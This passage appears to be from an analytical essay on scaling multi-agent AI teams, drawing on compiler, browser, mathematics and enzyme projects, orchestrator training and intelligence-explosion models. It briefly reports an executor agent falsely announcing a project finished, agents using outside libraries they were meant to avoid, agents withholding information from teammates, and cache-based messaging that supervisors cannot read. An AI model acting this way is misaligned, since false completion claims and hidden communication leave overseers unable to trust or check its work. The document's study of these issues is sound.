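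Lock files were enough to coordinate the agents while hundreds of tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small program to compile. The extra agents stopped helping when they moved on to the Linux kernel, because lock files prevent duplication only if there are separate tasks to claim, and the kernel was effectively one task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

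Carlini divided the work with the help of GCC, an established compiler that could already build the kernel. Each agent compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the selected files. If it failed, the agent switched some of them back to GCC and tried again to narrow down the source. The agents had different selections, so they could find and fix different bugs at the same time. They needed further tests to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

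With GCC as a reference, the project could use 16 copies again, although the copies were no better at cooperating. Few teams could divide their hardest problem this way, because most new products have no finished equivalent to compare against.

The project cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. Some of that reading was needed because every new session had to work out what state the project was in. Carlini also gave a few agents special jobs. One merged duplicate code, since models often write functions that already exist in a program, and others worked on speed, documentation and the overall design.

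By the end, new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked before. Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining faults but only partly succeeded. The compiled programs ran slower than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations turned off, and on one type of processor the compiler still needed GCC for an early step in starting Linux. Given the same project, an earlier model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. A better model made a clear difference, but there is no sign that more copies of Opus 4.6 would have fixed the remaining faults.

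### Cursor's change from equals to planners

Cursor, a company that makes coding software, also began with a team of equals. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents that shared a single file, where each one checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Some held the lock for too long or never released it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* puts the figure at one to three.

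A queue can easily cause a loss this large. If each agent needs the file for 20 minutes in every hour of work, the team can't do more than three hours' work in an hour, even with a thousand agents, because only one agent can have the file at a time. If each agent needs it for 30 minutes, the limit is two hours' work.

Carlini's agents also used locks, but each lock covered one task, so an agent that held a lock for a long time delayed only agents that wanted the same task. Cursor's lock covered a shared file listing all the tasks. This suggests that the shared file caused much of the delay, and that the agents' equal status alone doesn't explain it. But when Cursor dropped the locks and rejected an agent's update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it, the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts of the project.

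Cursor then separated the roles, and needed several attempts to get them right:

- **A planner, an executor, workers and a judge.** The planner set out the work, the executor gave it to workers, and the judge decided whether another round was necessary. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't easily change partway through.
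- **One executor that planned continuously.** It no longer had to wait for every worker, but it had too many duties. It paused at random, stopped starting new agents, did the work itself and announced that the project was finished when it wasn't.
- **Planners at several levels.** A root planner is responsible for the whole project and can give parts of it to subplanners, which can divide their parts again. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the code, without contacting any other worker, and sends one report to the planner that requested the task.

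The last design worked with hundreds of agents. As in Brooks's surgical teams, most of them didn't have to communicate with one another. A worker's report covered the finished work, any concerns and any unexpected findings, so a planner could learn what had happened without reading everything the worker had read.

Cursor also tried a central *integrator*, an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes. It quickly became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to send their changes through it. The workers could resolve conflicts between their changes themselves, so Cursor removed the integrator and kept the hierarchy only for handing out work.

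Strict quality control caused similar delays. When Cursor required every saved change to be free of errors, one typing mistake could stop the whole team. Many agents would abandon their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. The team got more done when Cursor tolerated a small, steady number of errors. Lin suggests having an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and clean it up for release.

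Disk speed also limited the team, because hundreds of agents were compiling the browser on one machine. In a later run, the agents split the code into many self-contained parts. They then spent far less time waiting for compilation, and the run went several times faster.

### How good was the browser?

The team peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour and wrote over a million lines of code, but these figures don't measure the browser's quality. Lin acknowledges several weaknesses. An early version's design could not grow into a full browser. Agents sometimes wrote code that wasted memory or froze, and they spent time on obscure features until they had clearer instructions. They also used some outside libraries, despite being meant to build the browser from scratch. In an interview that Willison quotes, the project's creator says that Cursor never meant the browser to be usable software and wanted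 to see how agents behave when many work together.

Lin says the system scales linearly in tokens, meaning that twice as many agents process about twice as many tokens. But a team can process twice as many tokens without writing twice as much useful code. Lin reports that the agents used trillions of tokens. If all of these went into the browser, it took more than a million tokens per line, compared with about 21,000 for Carlini's compiler. The programs are too different for a fair comparison of the two organisations, and the total may include other projects. Still, the roughly fiftyfold gap is a reason not to take the size of Cursor's team as a sign of efficiency.

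Anthropic has observed that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, sending a clear request and getting a result back. They do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Cursor's experience fits this observation, since its workers are close to being tools. The controlled experiments also found that self-organised teams often lost time, but Zhan and colleagues' 128 equal agents outperformed smaller teams, so a hierarchy isn't always necessary. The compiler project didn't need one until the work could no longer be divided, and even then a manager with no way to split the kernel bug wouldn't have helped.

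### Ten thousand agents on one mathematical problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a team of agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI began on September 1, 2026, with several famous open problems. It divided the agents into groups and let them message only others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. This ensured that agents worked on both possibilities, even if the model strongly favoured one.

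The agents first succeeded on an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that such a fluid can also reach infinite speed, in this case with no outside force. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising remaining problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium Prize problems, and gave them the Euler proof.

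OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and give the groups new instructions based on them. The group that found the proof had received these instructions and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

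This arrangement let groups develop their own ideas before hearing about the others', which reduces the risk that thousands of copies all settle on one early approach. Pooling the insights later let useful discoveries reach the other groups. A summary for each group also takes far less reading than messages between all the agents. OpenAI doesn't describe how the agents divided the work within a group, so this isn't evidence for organising a group's members either as equals or in a hierarchy.

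### What do 2.7 million messages suggest?

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. With 10,000 agents, that averages roughly 13 million tokens and 270 messages each, or about three messages an hour. Each agent wrote about 48,000 tokens per message sent.

Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so the team sent about 0.05 messages per pair. If each message went to one agent, at least 94% of the pairs never contacted each other directly. The team would have needed 100 million messages, 37 times as many as it sent, for every agent to message every other agent once.

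These averages could be quite inaccurate. OpenAI gives the team's size only as an order of magnitude. Other groups that worked on the problem may have sent some of the messages, and many agents probably joined late. A message could also have gone to several agents at once, so more pairs of agents may have communicated than the message count suggests.

Even so, the members of a very large team evidently don't all need to keep up with one another. In Gunther's formula, the work of doing so eventually slows a growing team. But the same averages would fit a team in which thousands of agents worked mostly alone while a small number made the progress. We can't tell from the message count which happened, because a single message with the crucial idea might matter more than the other 2.7 million.

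### Why the Euler result isn't a fair comparison

The Euler team used about 5,000 agent-hours (100 agents for 50 hours). If the Navier–Stokes effort had run 10,000 agents for all 88 hours, it would have used 880,000 agent-hours, 176 times as many. The actual total is probably much lower, because OpenAI enlarged that effort only after it had the Euler proof.

This doesn't show that the larger team was less efficient. Navier–Stokes was a harder problem, and the larger team started with the smaller one's proof. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the project, so some of the progress may have come from better agents rather than more of them.

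Some steps in the project had to be done in order, however many agents were available. The enlarged team used the Euler proof, so that work had to come first, and the Lean version had to wait for the finished proof. Checking took 17 of the project's 105 hours, or about a sixth. Even if the discovery had taken no time, the project would have been only about six times as fast.

People had done an even longer chain of work before the agents started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which departed from the methods most mathematicians were using. Martínez-Zoroa introduced it in a 2021 dissertation, and by 2023 the pair had used it on a version of the Euler equations. The remaining difficulty was to make the outside force smooth. This case therefore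 doesn't refute Soares's argument that some research needs years of consecutive thought, since people had already spent those years, but it does show that agents can do the rest very quickly.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems it attempted, which Willison (2026) calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens went to Navier–Stokes, which would cost about $6.5 million at that price. The other 170 billion went to the Euler equations and to problems for which OpenAI reported no solution. Leaving out those unsuccessful attempts would overstate the return on large teams.

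Credit is also in dispute because Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used OpenAI's tools for related work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of the tools improved its models.

### Searching for an unusual enzyme

Searching a large database is easier to divide among agents than proving a theorem. In Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), agents searched DNA for unfamiliar families of proteins and found an enzyme system next to a series of repeated sequences. A similar pattern first led biologists to notice CRISPR, which is now the basis of gene-editing medicines.

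About 950 agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences, or about 210 each, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (2026). CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that the search took 21 hours. Agents can examine different sequences without knowing each other's findings, so the speed of this stage should increase almost in proportion to the number of agents. If coordination took no time, half as many agents would have needed about 42 hours.

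The later stages are harder to speed up by adding agents. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them down to 20 for further study. This meant comparing the candidates, and researchers then had to do laboratory tests. If a laboratory can study only 20 candidates at a time, doubling the number of agents might provide a better 20, but it wouldn't double the number of discoveries. The benefit of adding more agents would also shrink, as it does whenever the best is chosen from many attempts.

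The discovery also depended on one agent recognising something unusual. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that an agent noticed the repeats by eye. A larger team can look in more places and is more likely to come across such a pattern. But if the model can't recognise a pattern as interesting, all 950 copies may overlook it.

Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. If that direction narrowed the search, less of the success was due to the number of agents.

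### Would fewer agents have done as well?

None of the four projects repeated the same job with fewer agents, so none measured the marginal return on extra agents. For example, 1,000 agents might have solved Navier–Stokes in 90 hours, only two hours slower than OpenAI's 10,000, or they might have needed a year. OpenAI's figures are consistent with either. Lin set out to learn whether ten times the computing power could produce ten times the meaningful output, but reports no comparison that would answer the question. The four results therefore can't refute sceptics such as Naam (2026), who doubts in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large numbers of parallel agents will bring dramatic gains in capability.

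The closest later case is Anthropic's work on writing a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. Dozens of agents and a researcher did this in September 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that did it again.

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
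| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines in the proof | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |

The larger team was about nine times as fast and used a third of the tokens, but it also had a newer model. It started with 47 lemmas, or intermediate results, that the first team had already proved, and it had a list of 60 statements to prove on the way to the theorem. These advantages could account for much of the saving, and a shorter proof takes less time to write however many agents work on it.

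The thousand agents seem to have been less busy than the first team. Each wrote about 70,000 tokens an hour, compared with more than 225,000 for each member of the first team, if that team had fewer than a hundred agents. Many of the thousand may have spent much of their time waiting for tasks or for Lean to check their work, though a better model may also simply write less.

Both Fermat teams depended on a good record of which agent was doing what. Early attempts in the first project failed because agents lost track of the project's state. Anthropic then adopted Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that stores each statement with the smaller statements needed to prove it. Agents could look up which statements were ready to work on and search for existing results to reuse. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory's account, reports that the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems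 this way. Anthropic also kept statements and proofs in separate files, which made checking faster.

The later team did not use Prove2Me. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and they all used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The database could handle changes from a thousand agents at once, whereas Cursor's twenty agents had to wait their turn to use a single file. Each agent also had its own virtual machine, because when 100 agents shared one, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart.

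Cleaner comparisons of team size still come from experiments such as Zhan and colleagues' work on rebuilding programs. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a team of communicating agents solved as many unfamiliar puzzles as a group four times its size whose agents worked separately. The advantage grew with team size, but separate agents could do better when computing power was limited or when the agents had no clear way to measure their progress.

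## Can agents be designed or trained to work in larger teams?

Developers trained most of the agents in these teams to work alone, and people or fixed programs usually decided how the agents would cooperate. To make more copies useful at once, an owner can divide the work better, train the agents to cooperate, or give them a faster way to communicate.

### Dividing a job into modules

Brooks came to accept Parnas's advice that programmers should see only how their own parts connect to the rest. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) used a small indexing program to show that it matters where a program is divided. The program takes lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically.

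The obvious design has one *module*, or self-contained part, for each step: reading, shifting, sorting and printing. These modules share tables in memory, so changing how the tables store characters means changing every module. In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the lines and the others call it to get the characters they need, so a change in storage affects only that module.

Programmers can also start sooner with this design. If modules share tables, the groups writing them must first work out detailed formats together. In Parnas's design, they only have to agree on the names of some functions and their inputs and outputs. This shortens a step on the critical path, because nobody can work independently until the groups have agreed.

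Parnas argued from this example but didn't measure how much time the design saved. Good connections between modules are also hard to design. Parnas admitted that his own version unnecessarily specified the order of the shifted lines, which ruled out some reasonable programs. If a team keeps changing the connections, everyone who uses them has to keep talking to each other.

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark argued in *Design Rules* (2000) that modules also make repeated attempts more valuable, because designers can try several versions of each module and keep the best. Suppose a program has 25 modules that run one after another, and each module's running time varies between attempts with a standard deviation of one second. If ten copies each write the whole program, the fastest program should run about 8 seconds faster than average. If the owner combines the fastest version of each module, the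 program should run about 38 seconds faster than average. The copies do the same amount of work in both cases, but to combine modules the owner has to be able to test each one separately, and the versions have to fit together.

### Replacing discussion with checks

Agents can avoid a lot of discussion if a program can check their work. Suppose one agent needs a lemma that another is trying to prove. They have to agree on what the lemma states, but once the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the first agent can use the lemma without reading the proof or trusting whoever wrote it. The agents share only the lemma's statement, much as Parnas's modules share only their interfaces and hide how they work inside. A test suite does something similar for software, but less reliably, because it covers only the cases someone thought to test.

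Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, give two formulas that show why this matters more as teams grow. In a coordination problem, each of N agents holds a fact that the answer requires. If each transfer of a fact succeeds with probability q, the chance that a particular agent collects all the others' facts is

q^(N − 1)

If each agent in a search problem finds the answer alone with probability p, the formula for repeated tries gives the chance that at least one agent succeeds. The table uses q = 99% and p = 1%.

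| Agents | A particular agent collects every fact | At least one agent finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.996% |

An easy test for correct answers can turn the first kind of problem into the second, because agents that would otherwise have to pool their evidence and agree can work separately, and the team needs only one success. The table exaggerates the difference between the two kinds because real agents can resend a lost message, though resending takes time.

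*SwarmResearch* (2026) applies this to optimisation problems, where a program can score every attempt. An orchestrator chooses which earlier solutions the other agents should build on. The system matched or beat the rival methods on 13 of 15 problems.

Automatic checking doesn't remove all coordination. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it is worth proving, so somebody still has to plan the proof. Most business plans and legal arguments have no automatic test. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a substitute in which each agent is told what it must deliver, what evidence it must supply and the conditions for acceptance. A supervisor reviews the work before merging it. This makes review more systematic, but a supervisor with the same weights as the worker may miss the same mistakes.

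### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that developers would stop writing detailed instructions for agent teams and instead train models to organise themselves. Users used to get better answers by telling models to think step by step, but further training made this unnecessary. Epoch AI expected the same to happen with teams, because an agent working on a task can judge how many helpers it needs better than a designer who must decide in advance.

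Five months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, whose "agent swarm" has an orchestrator that creates *subagents* to do parts of a job. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no other industrial system whose developer had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the training works like this:

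1. The orchestrator receives a task and decides at each stage whether to use a tool itself or create subagents. The task doesn't tell it to divide the work, but many tasks are too large for one agent to finish within the limits.
2. The subagents work at the same time and return their results. They run on a fixed earlier version of the model.
3. The orchestrator produces an answer, and the attempt receives a score.
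4. Training adjusts the orchestrator's weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The subagents' weights don't change.

The score, or reward, has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + quality of the answer

λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that Moonshot chose, unrelated to the λ that economists use for duplicated research. Without the first part, training tends towards *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. This probably happens because an untrained orchestrator divides work badly, so it scores higher by working alone and never gets enough practice at dividing work. But an orchestrator rewarded for creating subagents can create dozens with nothing useful to do. The second part discourages this by rewarding finished subtasks. Both weights fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends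 only on the answer.

Moonshot limits each attempt's critical path instead of its total work. The critical path includes, for each stage, the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to create three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps. Dividing the same work into parts of 20, 21 and 21 steps would reduce the count to 22, but adding a fourth subagent without shortening the 40-step part would leave it at 41.

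### How much faster is the swarm?

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, one K2.5 agent answered 60.6% of questions correctly and the swarm answered 78.4%. On WideSearch, which requires gathering many separate facts, one agent scored 72.7% and the swarm scored 79.0%. The swarm reached a given WideSearch score 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent, with the largest speedup at the highest scores. These comparisons combine the effects of training, extra agents and extra computing power, so they don't show how much the training contributed.

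Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, lists up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls for the swarm. Its *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists limits of 300 subagents and more than 4,000 calls for K2.6, released in April 2026, but the advertised speed-up is still 4.5 times. Dividing that by the number of subagents would give an efficiency of 4.5% with 100 and 1.5% with 300. Most jobs probably use fewer subagents, so actual efficiency may be higher. The swarm now runs on a newer model, Kimi K3, and a swarm job costs several times as much as a job for an ordinary agent.

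Running more subagents at once doesn't guarantee a larger speed-up. In *SwarmBench* (2026), K2.5 kept more subagents busy than any other orchestrator, but its speed-up was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used slightly fewer. Avoiding waiting and repeated work mattered more than the number of subagents running.

### Training the whole team

Moonshot kept the subagents fixed during training because a team's success or failure is weak evidence of how well any one member did. A team may answer correctly even though one subagent reported nonsense. The drawback is that fixed subagents can't learn to write the reports that the orchestrator needs.

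In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained both roles together and had another AI model judge each report. The training did not penalize helpful reports when the team failed or reward misleading ones when it succeeded. The table compares this method with simpler ones on BrowseComp, all starting from the same version of the small model Ling-3-Flash.

| Training | Correct answers | Steps on the critical path |
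|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 72.5% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.4% | 422 |
| Both roles, with the same credit for everyone | 71.0% | 323 |
| Both roles, with credit adjusted for each report | 73.5% | 244 |

The one-percentage-point gain over the starting point could be luck, but the critical path became about 40% shorter. Training only the orchestrator didn't help, though this didn't test Moonshot's full method, which also rewarded creating subagents.

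Wu and colleagues also compared models working alone and in teams on the same budget. The original Ling-3-Flash scored 59% alone and 58% in a team. After all its training, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% in a team, so it had become better at cooperating as well as at the task. Three larger models that didn't have this training gained 6 to 9 points from working in teams. All three scored above 60% alone, well above the 45% at which Kim and colleagues expected extra agents to stop helping.

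The speed-ups were modest, between 1.4 and 1.7 times. Wu and colleagues calculated them by dividing a team's total steps by the steps on its critical path. This method ignores delays from slow tools. Moonshot measured how much sooner a swarm reached a target score, so its figure of 4.5 times isn't directly comparable. The tasks also differ. Finding one obscure fact often means following clues in order, whereas WideSearch tasks require many facts that agents can look up separately.

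### Teams without an orchestrator

Jha and colleagues trained teams of four equal agents, all very small models, and let them decide when to send and read messages. Every agent received the same reward, based on whether any of them got the right answer. In one task, each agent held a number and the team had to produce the full sorted list. Teams with the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list, many stopped sending their numbers, and success fell to 13%. Yadav and colleagues had also seen agents withhold information, and this result suggests that the training reward can cause or prevent it.

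In the other task, the agents searched a maze of rooms for an exit, which any of them could find alone. Without messages, they tended to try the same doors first. Agents that could communicate claimed different branches and reported dead ends, which cut repeated exploration by nearly half. Four communicating agents did almost as well as six agents trained and run separately. The advantage shrank with larger teams, because separate agents nearly always found the exit too.

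What the agents learned still helped in teams larger than four. On the sorting task, teams of twelve did better than teams trained in other ways, but teams of sixteen struggled under every training method. Better training therefore raised the useful team size without removing the limit. The experiment had one training run per method, and larger models might do better.

### Passing internal states instead of text

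Agents normally send each other text, which is slow because the sender has to write it one token at a time and the receiver has to process it again. As a model reads, it calculates a set of numbers for each token and stores them in a *KV cache*, which it consults when writing the next token. An agent could send part of this cache instead of a written summary.

*Agent Primitives* (2026) joins the sender's cache to the receiver's instructions in every layer and renumbers the positions, so the receiver can continue as if it had read everything itself. The experiments use only agents with the same model, because the cached values would mean something different in another model. Sharing caches this way is one of the few ways in which identical weights directly improve communication. Some other methods translate caches between different models.

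*KVCOMM* (2025) found that three agents on one H100 chip processed their input about 6.7 times as fast on average when they reused caches for text that several of them needed. If processing input originally took a fifth of a job's time, the whole job would run only about 1.2 times as fast, because the agents would still have to write their answers and wait for their tools.

Caches are also much larger than text. In Llama 3 70B, each token's entry takes up about 330 kilobytes, so a 10,000-token document takes up 3.3 gigabytes as a cache, compared with about 40 kilobytes as text. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) therefore proposes sending only the most useful layer. Since Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, that would reduce the cache sent to about 41 megabytes.

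Sending caches could spare agents the work of writing summaries and preserve details that summaries leave out. But a cache still takes up room in the receiver's context, and sending one doesn't prevent conflicting changes to shared files. People supervising the team would also be unable to read its messages.

### Would one better agent be enough?

An agent that can hold a whole project in its context doesn't need to exchange messages with other agents. Moonshot tested K2.5 with a context of 256,000 tokens, and according to SemiAnalysis, K3 can handle a million. As models improve, many jobs that now go to teams may suit a single agent. For simple tasks whose steps must happen in order, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) already recommends one agent that reviews its own work.

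Epoch AI replies that a large context isn't always an advantage, because models can confuse similar pieces of text within it. A large context can also waste memory, since an agent that does five unrelated tasks in a row still keeps the first four in its cache during the fifth, while five separate agents would each keep only their own. But Epoch AI accepts that teams offer large gains only when the parts of a job don't need much shared context, and that nobody knows what proportion of work meets this condition.

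A longer context also doesn't make an agent write faster. At 100 tokens a second, one agent can write about 60 million tokens in a week, so a job that needs more than that in a week requires a faster agent or more than one. The 16 agents that built Anthropic's C compiler wrote 140 million tokens in two weeks. One agent could write that much in 16 days if it never had to read anything or wait for a test, so a model that was somewhat faster or needed somewhat fewer tokens might do such a job alone. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion tokens, which would take one agent 41 years. Even if a better model needed a tenth as many, it would take four years to do alone what the team did in 88 hours.

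## How much faster would research go with many more AI researchers?

AI companies are trying to automate their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if they succeed, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems, and like Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, it is only a headcount.

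AI research differs from writing a compiler because its results can increase the number of workers. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, which can then improve the software further. If this loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating and years of advances arrive within months, which people call an *intelligence explosion*. A penalty for working in parallel would shrink the initial speedup and could also prevent further acceleration.

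### The standard formula

Economists usually start from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of technology and L the number of researchers. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to

L^λ / A^β

The exponent β (unrelated to Gunther's) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve technology half as fast once A has quadrupled.

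L^λ is the effective research effort. Economists call the effect behind λ "stepping on toes". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains a λ below 1 as parallel researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 32% if λ is 0.4.

| Increase in researchers | Effort at λ = 0.4 | Effort at λ = 0.6 | Effort at λ = 0.7 |
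|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 4 times | 5 times |
| 50 times | 4.8 times | 10 times | 15 times |
| 1,000 times | 16 times | 63 times | 126 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 251 times | 3,981 times | 15,849 times |

Small differences in λ matter a great deal at this scale. A thousand times as many researchers would do about eight times as much research if λ is 0.7 as they would if it is 0.4.

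Under this formula, each tenfold increase in researchers multiplies effort by the same amount, however many there already are, so effort never reaches a ceiling, as it does in Amdahl's formula, or a peak, as it does in Gunther's. The penalty applies only to adding researchers, so if the existing ones thought fifty times as fast and never had to wait for anything, they would do fifty times the work in a year.

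### Where do the values of λ come from?

Modellers mostly choose λ by judgement. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 in an example, and *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* starts from 0.7 when testing an earlier model of Davidson's. The 0.4 in the table is one of the lowest values in these debates, and it is based on little more than a recollection of studies of software engineers.

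Measurements of teams don't narrow the range much. If we treat the two studies of open-source projects as estimates of λ, they give values from about 0.14 to 1.33. When Zhan and colleagues' agents rebuilt pandoc, sixteen times as many agents worked about three times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.4. But that estimate comes from a single program, progress was scored every half-hour, and the agents were rebuilding existing software rather than doing research.

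It is also hard to estimate λ from history, because the number of researchers and the level of technology have risen together. If progress slows relative to the number of researchers, λ may be low or β may be high. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill nevertheless estimated both for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues average their results and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, so there is no penalty.

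I would not expect that to hold for millions of copies, and there are good reasons to doubt the estimates. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas spread. Computing power also grew quickly in the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better-equipped laboratories.

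### When does progress speed itself up?

Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and doubling the quality of the software doubles the number of copies the chips can run. L then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to

A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the *returns to research effort*. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

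*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates this with AI copies that each write one paper a month. Once they have written enough papers to double the software's efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Ideas get harder to find in both of the cases it considers. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in the first case, and one and a half times as many in the second.

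| Doubling | Copies | Papers needed, first case | Months | Papers needed, second case | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Progress slows toward a halt in the first case and keeps accelerating in the second. In the second case, any number of doublings would fit within eight months. That can't literally happen, because software would approach some physical limit first and r would fall below 1.

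The example has no penalty for working in parallel, since eight copies write eight papers a month. With a λ of 0.6, they would write only about 3.5. In the second case, each doubling would then take almost exactly two months, so growth would be steady instead of explosive.

### Counting the penalty twice

However, this penalty should not be applied to an r estimated from history, because that r already includes it. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research workforce grew. If both grew at steady rates, the standard formula requires β times the growth rate of technology to equal λ times the growth rate of research. Technology's growth rate divided by research's is therefore λ/β, which is r. Tadepalli points out that λ cannot be estimated separately from the other parameters with this kind of data.

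Suppose software efficiency has doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers, so r is 1.4. This figure already includes the effect of duplicated work, because the researchers in the data were duplicating one another's work. Multiplying it by 0.6 to allow for duplication would count that effect twice, and would lower r to 0.84, which changes the prediction from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

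A further reduction makes sense only if λ falls as the workforce grows. If β is 0.5 and λ drops from 0.7 to 0.3 when millions of copies join, r drops from 1.4 to 0.6 and progress slows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers might first take the research tasks that are easiest to divide, so that the remaining ones get steadily harder to share. However, λ could be higher for copies than it was for people, since copies need no training and share a vocabulary.

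λ affects the pace of an explosion as well as whether one occurs. With their averages, and software that currently doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. If λ were 0.6 and β were lower too, so that r stayed the same, the same calculation would give about 37 months.

### How good are the estimates of r?

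Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are about 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision, while Erdil and colleagues estimate about 0.8 for computer chess. The plausible range for language models is 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for computer vision and chess both include 1, so progress in those fields might either accelerate or fade.

Eth and Davidson start from an earlier estimate that r is 1.4 for computer vision. Such estimates measure how much less computing power it takes to train a system to a given standard, and leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training. Allowing for both, they put r between 1 and 4, then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments. They conclude that an explosion is at least decently likely, but that nobody can be confident either way.

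Davidson and Houlden set out their adjustments one by one:

- They double 1.4 to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training.
- They lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing.
- They lower it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for easy gains on ever larger machines.
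- They lower it to 1.2 because software would be closer to its limits by then.

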